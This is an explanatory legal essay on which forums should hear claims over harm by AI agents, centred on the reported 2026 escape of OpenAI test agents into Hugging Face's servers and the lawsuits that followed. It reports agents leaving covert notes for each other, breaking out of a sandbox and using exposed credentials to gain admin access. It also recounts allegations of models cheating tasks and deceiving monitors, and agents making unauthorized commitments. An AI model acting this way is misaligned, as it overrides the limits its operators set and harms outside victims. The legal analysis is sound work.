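# Which courts and tribunals should decide cases of harm by autonomous AI agents

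## AI agents, the harms they cause and what a forum decides

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or buying goods, with little human direction. Businesses use agents to write software and process orders, and individuals use them to book flights and answer messages. Some of these actions cause harm, and someone then has to decide who pays and what must stop. A forum is any body with the power to decide such a dispute, including courts, tribunals, government agencies, compensation schemes and private arbitrators.

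Disputes over harm by AI agents are likely to increase. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are rapidly becoming more common, incidents are rising, and safety practices are still immature.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) contrasts drafting an email, which the user then sends or doesn't, with booking the cheapest flight to a conference. To book the flight, an agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking with no further human input.

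Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for the 30 products documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. The system has to work with little oversight, break a broad objective into steps, change things outside the conversation, and cope with vague instructions. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls (commands to outside software, such as a web search or a file edit) without human help, and for the ability to write to a computer as well as read from it. Most importantly for a court, they also point out that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, for example by running malicious code, whereas an agent can break into a website directly.

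So an agent may cause damage without the human decision that would normally come first. Yao retells a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed, without anyone's authorization, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

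### Who stands behind an agent

The developer is the company that builds an AI system, the deployer is the person or company that puts it to use, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. Heyneman is both deployer and user when he runs an agent for himself. When a customer talks to an airline's agent, the airline is the deployer and the customer is the user. The principal is the person or company the agent acts for, who may have to answer for what it does.

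An ordinary agency relationship, such as that between a homeowner and an estate agent, has two parties. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls the developer of an AI agent a "third person in the room". Often there is a fourth, because the company that sells the agent may have built it on another company's model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. They also found that most agents do not disclose by default that they are AI, so a victim may not know that an agent was involved or whose it was, and sometimes nobody behind it can be found.

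The agent itself cannot be the defendant. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, explain that US law treats an AI system as property, with no rights or duties, and that federal procedure makes the capacity to sue or be sued a threshold question. Idaho and Utah have passed statutes that rule out legal personhood for AI. When a dog bites someone, the victim sues its owner or keeper, and every case of harm by an AI agent similarly needs a responsible person or company.

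Finding someone to hold liable can be hard. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent launches smaller agents, which copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and the developer sold a general-purpose tool, so each can argue that the agent acted independently. They call the result an accountability chasm. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks such worries are overdone. He argues that AI agents largely resemble other products, and that courts already handle comparable uncertainty in medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure whether a different treatment would have saved the patient. He would make only a few changes to tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence).

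Herbosch probably has the stronger argument for ordinary damage. The market-report example relies on copyright rules about intentional copying and about liability for someone else's copying. A business suing for negligence has to prove only that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused its loss. Proving this still takes work, however. Yao would have courts read the log of the interaction between user and agent to find where the agent departed from its assigned task. The deployer or the developer will usually hold that log, so the forum needs the power to order its release and someone able to read it.

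### Four questions about one damaged shop

Suppose a marketing company in California uses an agent developed by another California company to collect product listings. The agent gets into the inventory system of a shop in Texas and overwrites its records, at a cost of $90,000. The shop has never dealt with either company.

Four questions follow, and people often run them together: who is liable, which law applies, which forum decides, and whether the winner can collect.

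Liability rules determine whether the deployer, the developer, both or neither must pay for harm. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts the policy options into three types. Tort liability makes a responsible party pay, and the threat of payment encourages care. Immunity protects companies from suit in exchange for precautions such as outside audits. No-fault compensation pays people who suffer a defined injury, without requiring proof that anyone was careless.

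Choosing a court does not settle which law applies, because a Texas court can apply California law and vice versa. The choice of law can change the result. Yao notes that a California statute, AB 316, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defense. A court applying Texas law to the shop's claim would not be bound by that statute.

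The choice of forum determines who hears the evidence, how fast, at what cost and with what expertise. It can also make one side more likely to win, though it doesn't decide the outcome.

If the shop wins in Texas, it still has to collect the money. California courts will enforce the judgment against the marketing company's property there, but if the company has no property, the shop will collect nothing. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar problem in Roman law. A master could give a slave a fund to trade with, and when a deal went bad, the creditor could recover from the master only up to the value of that fund, unless the master had ordered the deal himself.

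### The vocabulary of jurisdiction

Subject-matter jurisdiction is a forum's power to hear a kind of case. A Texas state trial court can hear a claim for damaged business records, but the US Tax Court cannot. A federal court could also hear this claim, because the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. When several forums share the power to hear a case, as the state and federal courts do here, they have concurrent jurisdiction and the claimant can choose between them. Jurisdiction is exclusive if only one forum has that power. For instance, appeals from certain federal agencies can go only to the federal court of appeals in Washington, D.C.

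Personal jurisdiction is a court's power over a particular defendant. California courts have it over both companies because both are at home there. A Texas court needs a link between each company and Texas. The deployer's agent accessed a computer in Texas, which helps establish jurisdiction over the deployer. The developer may reply that it only sold a product to a California customer and directed nothing at Texas.

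If the shop sues in a Texas state court, the two companies, as defendants, can probably transfer the case to a federal court, which is called removal. The shop must also have standing, the right to bring a particular claim, usually because the claimant has been harmed. The shop has standing because it was harmed, but a rival shop that is only alarmed by the news does not.

Preemption occurs when US federal law displaces state law. If Congress barred state-law claims over AI agents, the shop would lose its Texas negligence claim in both state and federal courts. Preemption changes which law applies but can leave the forum unchanged, a distinction people easily miss when arguing about "federal" and "state" control of AI. Channelling is a rule that sends all claims from one kind of event to one forum, one defendant or both. A channelling statute might require the shop, and everyone else harmed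 by the same agent, to sue only the deployer in a single federal court.

A contract can also change which forum decides a case. Herbosch separates people who choose to rely on an agent from outsiders it harms. The marketing company's contract with the developer may name a court or an arbitrator for their disputes. The shop has no such contract, so a private forum created by the developer's terms of service would normally have no authority over it.

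Klerman and Reilly (2016) argue in *Forum Selling* that some judges want more cases, for prestige, for the local economy or for re-election. A court engages in forum selling when it shapes its procedures to attract claimants who can choose where to sue. Courts have a reason to compete on fairness and speed when both sides agree on a court in a contract, but they compete by pleasing claimants when the claimant alone chooses. Klerman and Reilly therefore see limits on personal jurisdiction as a protection against biased judging, in addition to their usual purpose of sparing defendants a distant trial. If every court in the country could hear cases like the shop's, the few courts most eager for them could end up with a large share.

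### Specialized judges and concentrated cases

A specialized court hears a narrow range of cases or receives most cases of one kind. The political scientist Lawrence Baum calls the first feature judge concentration and the second case concentration in his 2011 book *Specializing the Courts*. Judge concentration is high when a judge hears only one kind of case, and case concentration is high when cases of one kind go to only a few judges, as Steve Vladeck explains in his review of the book for the law site Jotwell.

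US bankruptcy judges hear only bankruptcy cases, but there are more than three hundred of them, so judge concentration is high and case concentration is low. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on government requests for surveillance, has the reverse pattern. Its judges spend most of their time on other work, but every such request must go to them.

The two properties bring different benefits and risks. Judges who see the same kind of case every week gain experience with it, which could help them interpret agent logs. Having fewer judges should make rulings more consistent, but Baum (2010), in *Judicial Specialization and the Adjudication of Immigration Cases*, warns that it also makes outside influence easier, because anyone who cares about the field can concentrate on a handful of people. He does not think specialization has a uniform effect. According to Vladeck's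 review, Baum finds that it shifts the substance of decisions most readily when officials pick judges already committed to a policy, when judges have strong incentives to lean toward one side, or when the legislature creates the court along with rules that favor the same side. A proposal for an AI court that doesn't cover how its judges are chosen therefore omits much of what would determine the court's behavior.

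### How to recognize capture and gaps

A forum is captured when it consistently favors a group that appears before it often or influences who sits on it. AI companies are obvious candidates. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided litigants into "one shotters" and "repeat players". *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, by Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, places this division at the center of his account of who wins at trial. The Texas shop will probably sue over an AI agent only once, while a large developer may defend hundreds of such claims.

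A group's high win rate is weak evidence that it has captured a court. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* summarizes research in which governments generally did better in litigation than businesses, and businesses better than individuals. Money and experience could produce that pattern even if judges were neutral. A convincing case for capture needs a standard for what neutral decisions would look like, a lasting shift away from it, and some act by the favored group that helped cause the shift, such as lobbying over appointments or threatening a court's budget.

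Such traces appear in immigration adjudication, where the favored party is the government. Baum cites a report that 55 percent of immigration judges had previously worked in positions adversarial to immigrants, and research linking past work for the immigration agencies to fewer grants of asylum. He also describes how Attorney General John Ashcroft cut the size of the appeals board and apparently considered members' past decisions when choosing whom to remove. The correlation alone might reflect who applies for the job, but the removals are harder to explain that way.

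A gap is a harm for which no forum offers a usable remedy. Some gaps appear in court files, either as a dismissal because no available court has power over the defendant or as a judgment that nobody ever pays. Others appear only in records of incidents that nobody litigated. If the shop gets a full hearing and fails to prove carelessness, that is not a gap, because the shop had a forum.

### Sorting the harms

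The size of a harm, the number of victims and whether anyone can identify a principal largely determine which forum can handle it. Published incidents already vary on all three.

| Incident | Loss | Victims | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, an OpenAI agent, buys eggs without permission, 2025 (Haykel) | $31.43 | One user | Known |
| Support chatbot at Cursor, a coding-software company, invents a login policy, 2025 (Haykel) | Disrupted work, canceled subscriptions | Many customers | Known |
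| Agent commits its user to a Davos sponsorship, 2026 (Yao) | 24,000 francs promised, nearly 4,000 euros paid | One user | The user himself |
| Agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer who rejected its code, 2026 (Yao) | Reputation | One outsider | An operator who had not reviewed the post |

For the egg purchase, the filing fee and time spent in any ordinary court would exceed the loss, so the only practical forum is a refund desk or a very cheap tribunal. The Cursor incident involved a chatbot, but an agent could easily make the same error. It caused modest losses to many customers, few of whom had enough at stake to sue alone. Cursor apologized and issued refunds. If it had refused, those customers would have needed a group claim or a public agency acting for them.

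A single large loss with a known principal suits an ordinary court, which can order disclosure and hear experts. The Texas shop is in this position, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has already led to lawsuits. Large losses spread over thousands of victims are harder to handle, since the first claimants to win judgment may use up the defendant's money before the rest get a hearing. Where nobody can identify a principal, a court has no defendant to summon, and only insurance or a compensation fund, financed in advance, could pay the victim.

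## The Hugging Face intrusion and the lawsuits that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. A nonprofit and California's attorney general have since filed separate lawsuits over the intrusion in the San Francisco Superior Court, the state trial court for the city where OpenAI has its headquarters. Hugging Face is not a party to either lawsuit.

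### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It meant the agents to work separately and without access to the open internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), however, one agent left a note for others inside an internal software tool on May 12, and another reached the internet on May 26. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic took the tool offline. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the tool and restarted the tests, but by July 8 the agents had a new message board where they could leave notes for each other.

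Many of them were stuck on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, so they looked for answers elsewhere. On July 10 they found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several groups of the company's servers. They obtained a limited amount of private data and many more credentials, but none of this raised their test scores.

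Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). California's lawyers say the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). The shorter figure may cover only the main break-in.

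Accounts also conflict on how OpenAI learned of the attack. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had compromised its systems, but did not know whose it was. OpenAI writes that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, that its staff connected the alert to Hugging Face on July 20, and that it then notified Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The difference matters in court because a company that was monitoring its agents can better defend itself against a charge of recklessness, but may also have known more about what they were doing.

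Much of the public evidence comes from OpenAI or from work it commissioned. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first message and the first unauthorized internet access happened outside those dates. A court can order OpenAI to hand over records from May and June.

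### A nonprofit in the victim's place

On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission, took or used data from them and introduced malicious code. Each of these acts would violate section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer-crime law.

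Section 502 allows civil suits as well as prosecutions, but only the owner or lessee of the affected computers can sue. LASST was neither, so it sued under the Unfair Competition Law, a California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A business practice that breaks almost any other law counts as "unlawful" under this statute, so LASST can base its claim on a hacking offense.

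LASST separately claims that OpenAI acted unfairly, even if it broke no other law. The reasoning, as Lotz (2026) describes it in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, is that OpenAI makes unsafe decisions and leaves others to bear the consequences. LASST points to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organizations everywhere to make cyber defense an immediate priority.

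The Unfair Competition Law has its own standing rule, which since 2004 has required private claimants to show an injury and a loss of money or property. To meet it, LASST relies on lost staff time. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST says its employees put other projects aside and spent "dozens of hours" briefing regulators, advocacy groups and the public about the intrusion.

California law is fairly generous about this kind of injury, even though it sounds slight. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can sue if it spent staff time responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. That time must be independent of the lawsuit and of preparation for it. This is difficult for LASST to show because bringing lawsuits is a large part of its work. OpenAI can argue that the briefings were preparation for the case, and the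 judge would have to look at when LASST gave them and why.

A federal court would probably find that LASST lacks standing. In a 2024 case about access to the abortion drug mifepristone, the US Supreme Court held that an organization cannot create standing by spending money to oppose what a defendant does. State courts can apply their own standing rules, so the choice between state and federal court may determine whether a nonprofit with no other injury gets a hearing.

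LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, either directly or through its agents. It is not asking for damages, which the Unfair Competition Law would not allow. Under that law, a private claimant can obtain an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and, in some cases, the return of money the defendant took.

OpenAI told reporters that the incident was serious but that the lawsuit was "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

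### Why Hugging Face had not sued

Hugging Face would have had the simplest case. It owns or rents the servers, so it could sue directly under section 502 and claim compensation. It could also sue in federal court under the federal computer-crime statute. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called Hugging Face "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were structural reasons it had not acted.

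The public record suggests some possible explanations for those reasons. OpenAI (2026) first admitted its role on July 21, in a statement that included thanks from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, for the two companies' collaboration. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to a program that supplies its models for cyber defense. Four days later Delangue, who had met OpenAI's executives, asked the company for $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defenses and for publication of the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

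A lawsuit would have put that negotiation at risk. It would also have allowed OpenAI's lawyers to examine Hugging Face's security, since the agents got in partly through flaws in its software. Hugging Face's motives are inferred here, because neither company has to explain its legal strategy, but a business that depends on good relations with AI developers has clear reasons to prefer a private deal.

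Such a deal might serve Hugging Face well, but it would give the other targets in the California complaint no money, no precedent and no promise about future tests. The complaint lists earlier incidents at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, as well as foreign targets. Many victims may also learn of an intrusion only if the developer tells them. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems.

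A system that relies on victims to sue will therefore miss some serious cases, including ones where the victim is known, well advised and able to afford a lawyer. Hugging Face may still change its mind and sue, since Section 502 gives it three years from the act or from its discovery of the damage, whichever is later.

### The attorney general's suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's case on November 16. It appears to be the first by a US state over the intrusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). Bonta does not need to show that the state lost anything, because California law authorizes the attorney general to enforce the Unfair Competition Law on the public's behalf. His case therefore avoids the standing dispute that LASST faces.

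Bonta relies on the same statute but puts more weight on deception. He alleges that OpenAI promised safety and security while it developed models that cheat on tasks, deceive monitors and carry out cyberattacks, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. For this claim, the state has to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew internally, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack while it was happening.

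The other claim is public nuisance. In California this means a condition, such as polluted water, that harms health or interferes with people's use of property, and that affects a considerable number of people at once. A break-in at one company doesn't fit this definition well, so Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

His office alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing, a figure that Stanciuc traces to OpenAI's own disclosures to the attorney general. In one incident, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. Other agents reached employee records at outside organizations. The figure helps the nuisance claim because it suggests a continuing condition, but the count alone is weak evidence of severity. A court would need to know how many of the incidents involved outsiders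 and how many caused damage.

State courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer and threw out a $465 million judgment. California is therefore a relatively favorable state for Bonta's nuisance claim. But his case differs from the lead paint case because much of the danger he describes lies in future tests, whereas the paint was already on the walls.

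California wants an injunction, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and disgorgement of OpenAI's profits from the unlawful conduct. The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation, the total is $200,000. If each of the 700 agents is one, it is $1.75 million. If each person OpenAI misled is one, and there were a million of them, it would be $2.5 billion. To get disgorgement, the state would have to connect some of OpenAI's profits to unsafe testing, which is a problem because the company never sold the research model behind most of the attack.

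OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. Other labs' failures are not a defense to the claims, though they could influence what the judge regards as reasonable care. OpenAI's objection is stronger as a criticism of how cases reach this court, because an elected attorney general decides which companies to sue and a successor may have other priorities.

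The office has resources that a small nonprofit lacks. Bonta is building an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" with its own specialists, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He could also demand documents before suing. He subpoenaed OpenAI in September, but his office says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Now that the case is in court, a judge can rule on what OpenAI may withhold.

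### The defense that California removed

OpenAI wrote in August that its agents had taken "dangerous actions that no human directed". In many legal systems, that statement could support a defense that the AI acted autonomously. California bars this defense under AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. LASST says the statute covers OpenAI as both developer and deployer.

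The section takes one argument away from the defendant, but the claimant still has to prove every element of the underlying claim, including causation and, where the law requires it, carelessness or knowledge. The defendant can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable and can blame other people or companies.

The hard part of LASST's case is proving knowledge, because the hacking offenses it relies on require a person to act "knowingly". The cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins raised the same point about hacking law soon after the intrusion, telling Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the agents did it alone, but it does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

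LASST alleges that employees or officers had actual knowledge or were willfully blind, meaning roughly that they suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. Its best evidence comes from OpenAI, which says that an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, and that the company restarted its tests soon after the July 5 security incident. But OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled that incident did not know about the message board, and that its security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the tool. That looks more like poor containment than willful blindness. Someone who knows that agents have reached the internet also does not necessarily know that they are inside a particular company's servers.

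A plaintiff could also point to the agents' written reasoning. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. If a human employee had written that, a court would often treat the employee's knowledge as the company's. Extending this rule to software would be a large step, because US law treats an AI system as property. Section 1714.46 does not address whether the rule extends to AI systems.

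The section may also not cover either lawsuit, because it applies where AI is "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff", and the most obvious harm here fell on Hugging Face. LASST would have to argue that its lost staff time counts as such a harm, and Bonta would have to argue that harm to the public is harm to the state as plaintiff. OpenAI may contest both arguments. If it succeeds, the bar on the autonomy defense would not apply in either lawsuit, though it would still protect Hugging Face, which has not sued.

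Bonta's case depends less on showing what was known during the intrusion. He calls the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*), and foreseeability concerns the decisions people made before the tests began. LASST's unfairness claim has the same advantage. Both claims seem easier to prove than a knowing intrusion.

### Why the cases will probably stay in state court

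OpenAI would struggle to remove either case to federal court, which large companies often prefer. Both plaintiffs rely on California law, and LASST chose the state computer-crime statute over the federal one. A defense based on federal law, such as preemption, does not normally make a case removable.

Defendants can also remove some cases to federal court because the parties come from different states. A company sued in its home state, as OpenAI is here, generally cannot do this. California's suit cannot be removed on this ground at all, because a state is not a citizen of any state. Even if OpenAI moved LASST's case to federal court, the court would normally send it back to state court in San Francisco if it found that LASST lacked federal standing.

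Neither case appears to have moved to federal court or produced a ruling by early December 2026. The Superior Court can assign related cases to one judge, which would reduce the risk of conflicting orders. A judge will probably decide the central claims without a jury, because California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that the Unfair Competition Law gives no right to a jury trial, even when the state seeks penalties. The outcome would then depend heavily on how well a single generalist judge understands the evidence about the agents.

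### Florida and the Federal Trade Commission

Florida was already suing OpenAI when the intrusion happened. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, filed a ten-count case on June 1 in the state circuit court in Highlands County. It names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The claims concern ChatGPT and include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. At least eight states have sued over harm they attribute to the chatbot.

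In the complaint, Florida Attorney General Uthmeier asked the court to end the disputed practices "in the State of Florida". On September 28 he went much further and requested a temporary injunction against developing models without independent oversight. Lotz describes this second request as an attempt to stop OpenAI from developing its technology for now.

This would give a county-based court in Florida control over research that happens largely in California. The court has a clear link to OpenAI's sales of ChatGPT to Floridians, but a weaker one to tests of unreleased models. Enforcement would also be awkward, because states must generally respect one another's final judgments and a temporary injunction is not final. Florida would have to rely on its own sanctions against OpenAI, which does business there. A California court has power over OpenAI's conduct generally because the company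 is at home in the state.

Other states have so far put pressure on OpenAI without suing. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition that demanded answers about the breach, according to his office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If several of these states sue, different judges could impose different testing rules on OpenAI, which would in practice have to follow the strictest.

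The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, could avoid that problem with a single order. Bot Mutiny reports that the FTC has confirmed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It is unclear whether the investigation covers the intrusion. Hugging Face was a business with no role in the tests, and the FTC may concentrate on chatbots because it is looking for harm to consumers.

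### What each forum can order

| Proceeding | Available orders | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| LASST's suit, San Francisco | Injunction, attorneys' fees | No damages or civil penalties |
| California's suit, San Francisco | Injunction, civil penalties, disgorgement | No damages for Hugging Face |
| A suit by Hugging Face, not filed | Damages, injunction | No damages for other victims |
| Florida's suit, Highlands County | Injunction, civil penalties, damages, disgorgement | Weak link to testing in California |
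| FTC inquiry | Demands for documents, then an order to stop after a hearing | Usually no fine for a first violation |

Both San Francisco plaintiffs mainly want an injunction, and its usefulness will depend on its wording. LASST's proposed ban covers "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers, which Section 502 already forbids. The order would add the threat of punishment for contempt, but after another escape OpenAI could again argue that nobody knew.

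A more specific order would avoid this. The judge could require OpenAI to cut test systems off from the internet, to stop a test when agents begin to communicate without permission, or to report every escape within a day. Someone could then check whether OpenAI had complied. The judge would need technical help to write such rules and revise them as the models change, and might appoint an outside monitor to check compliance. OpenAI will probably argue that it has already fixed the problem, while LASST contends that the agents will probably break out again unless the court intervenes.

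Neither San Francisco case can compensate Hugging Face for its losses, even if both plaintiffs win everything they have asked for. Civil penalties go to public funds, and an injunction protects future targets. If Hugging Face never sues and its talks with OpenAI fail, it will bear its own losses.

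## Three kinds of dispute that existing courts and tribunals already hear

The lawsuits over the Hugging Face intrusion have not yet produced a ruling, but other courts and tribunals have already handled more familiar disputes over AI systems. An online tribunal in Canada ordered an airline to refund part of a fare. A US appeals court decided whether an AI company had broken computer-crime law by offering an agent that shops on Amazon. A California court assigned a dozen injury and death suits to one judge. Only the Amazon case involves an agent. The others concern chatbots, so some of their reasoning will not fit agents, though the same forums could hear similar claims about agents today.

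### A small refund from an airline

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt paid full price for two one-way tickets and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after the trip. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

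Moffatt claimed C$880 in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims of up to C$5,000 and a few other kinds of dispute. A single member, Christopher Rivers, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on written evidence without a hearing.

Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, a term that Moffatt, who had no lawyer, never used. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty of care, carelessly gave out misleading information, and caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Air Canada replied that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for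 everything on the website. Another page stated the policy correctly, but customers had no reason to trust that page over the chatbot.

Air Canada did not explain to the tribunal how its chatbot worked, supply the contract terms it relied on, or offer evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers therefore accepted Moffatt's figure, on the principle that a party who withholds relevant evidence without a good explanation probably does so because the evidence would hurt their case. Drawing that inference is a less expensive substitute for court-ordered disclosure. A small tribunal could do the same with an agent's log, by telling the company that it will lose the disputed point unless it produces the log.

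Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02. He made two C$10 errors in the addition, and his own figures support damages of C$670.88. Fast, cheap decisions will include some errors like this, and few people would litigate over C$20.

The tribunal was cheap to use. Filing a claim of this size online costs C$75, a decision costs another C$50, and an employee represented Air Canada. The ruling came about a year after the airline admitted the chatbot's mistake, which is quick for a lawsuit, though slow for a refund. If a company doesn't pay, the winner can file the order with the Provincial Court, where it has the same force as that court's own orders.

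The tribunal also publishes its reasons, so a dispute over a few hundred dollars became known around the world. However, the decision binds nobody else. In a message to a private law mailing list, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that treats the problem superficially, but expected many similar cases. Superficial analysis was enough here because a screenshot proved the mistake and the deployer was obvious. If an airline's AI agent booked the wrong flight, the same reasoning would apply with little change.

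### When a user's own agent buys the wrong thing

The reasoning in Moffatt's case helps less when the agent belongs to the buyer. In the Operator incident of 2025, the shop delivered exactly the eggs that the agent had ordered. The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also gives the shop some protection. As the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, nobody can deny a contract's validity solely because an "electronic agent" made it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. Congress left the courts to decide when an action is attributable. A user who asked only for a price comparison has a decent argument against paying, but the argument is weaker for a user who gave a vague order and a stored card number.

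Hardly anyone will take such a question to court over $31. The user will probably ask the card issuer for a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The issuer takes the money back from the merchant's bank, and the merchant can contest this with evidence. If the two banks still disagree, the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, decides. The loser pays a fee that can reach hundreds of dollars, so in a dispute over a box of eggs, one side will give up long before that stage.

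Congress wrote some of the rules for card disputes, and the card networks wrote the rest. Federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, but defines such use as use by another "person" who lacks actual, implied or apparent authority. Software is not a person, and the user gave it the card. A chargeback also puts the loss on the shop, which did nothing wrong, while the developer whose agent made the mistake takes no part in the process. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that identify agents and record what their users have authorized. These records should make disputes easier to decide, but the systems also give two private companies a lot of influence over what counts as a user's permission.

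A user who wants to recover money from the developer has to check the terms of service, because many consumer contracts contain an arbitration clause. The clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker and usually forbids group claims. The company writes the clause and picks the organization that runs the arbitration and supplies the procedure. The US Supreme Court upheld bans on group claims in 2011, though some pending liability bills would prohibit forced arbitration.

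Companies have sometimes regretted arbitration clauses, because they normally pay most of the arbitration fees. After more than 75,000 customers filed individual arbitration demands over Amazon's Alexa devices, Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 and sent customers to the courts of its home county in Washington state.

| Forum | Who writes the rules | Cost to the user | Speed | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
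| Civil Resolution Tribunal | The province and the tribunal | C$125 in Moffatt's case, refunded | About a year in Moffatt's case | Yes |
| Card dispute | Congress and the card networks | Usually nothing | At most 90 days for a credit-card issuer to resolve a billing error | No |
| Consumer arbitration | The company and the arbitration provider | Roughly $200 to file with a large provider | Usually months | Rarely |

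For a single wrong purchase, few procedures work better than a card dispute. Bank clerks and typical arbitrators won't know much about agents, but a dispute this small can usually be decided from the user's instructions and the receipt. Card disputes work less well when an agent makes the same mistake for thousands of people, because each person gets a private answer from a bank and no one outside the card system can see the pattern.

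### Amazon takes a shopping agent to court

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI startup, is about who may use an online shop. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

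Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity launched the browser anyway and chose not to have it send a label showing when an agent was at work. Amazon could have used that label to block the Assistant.

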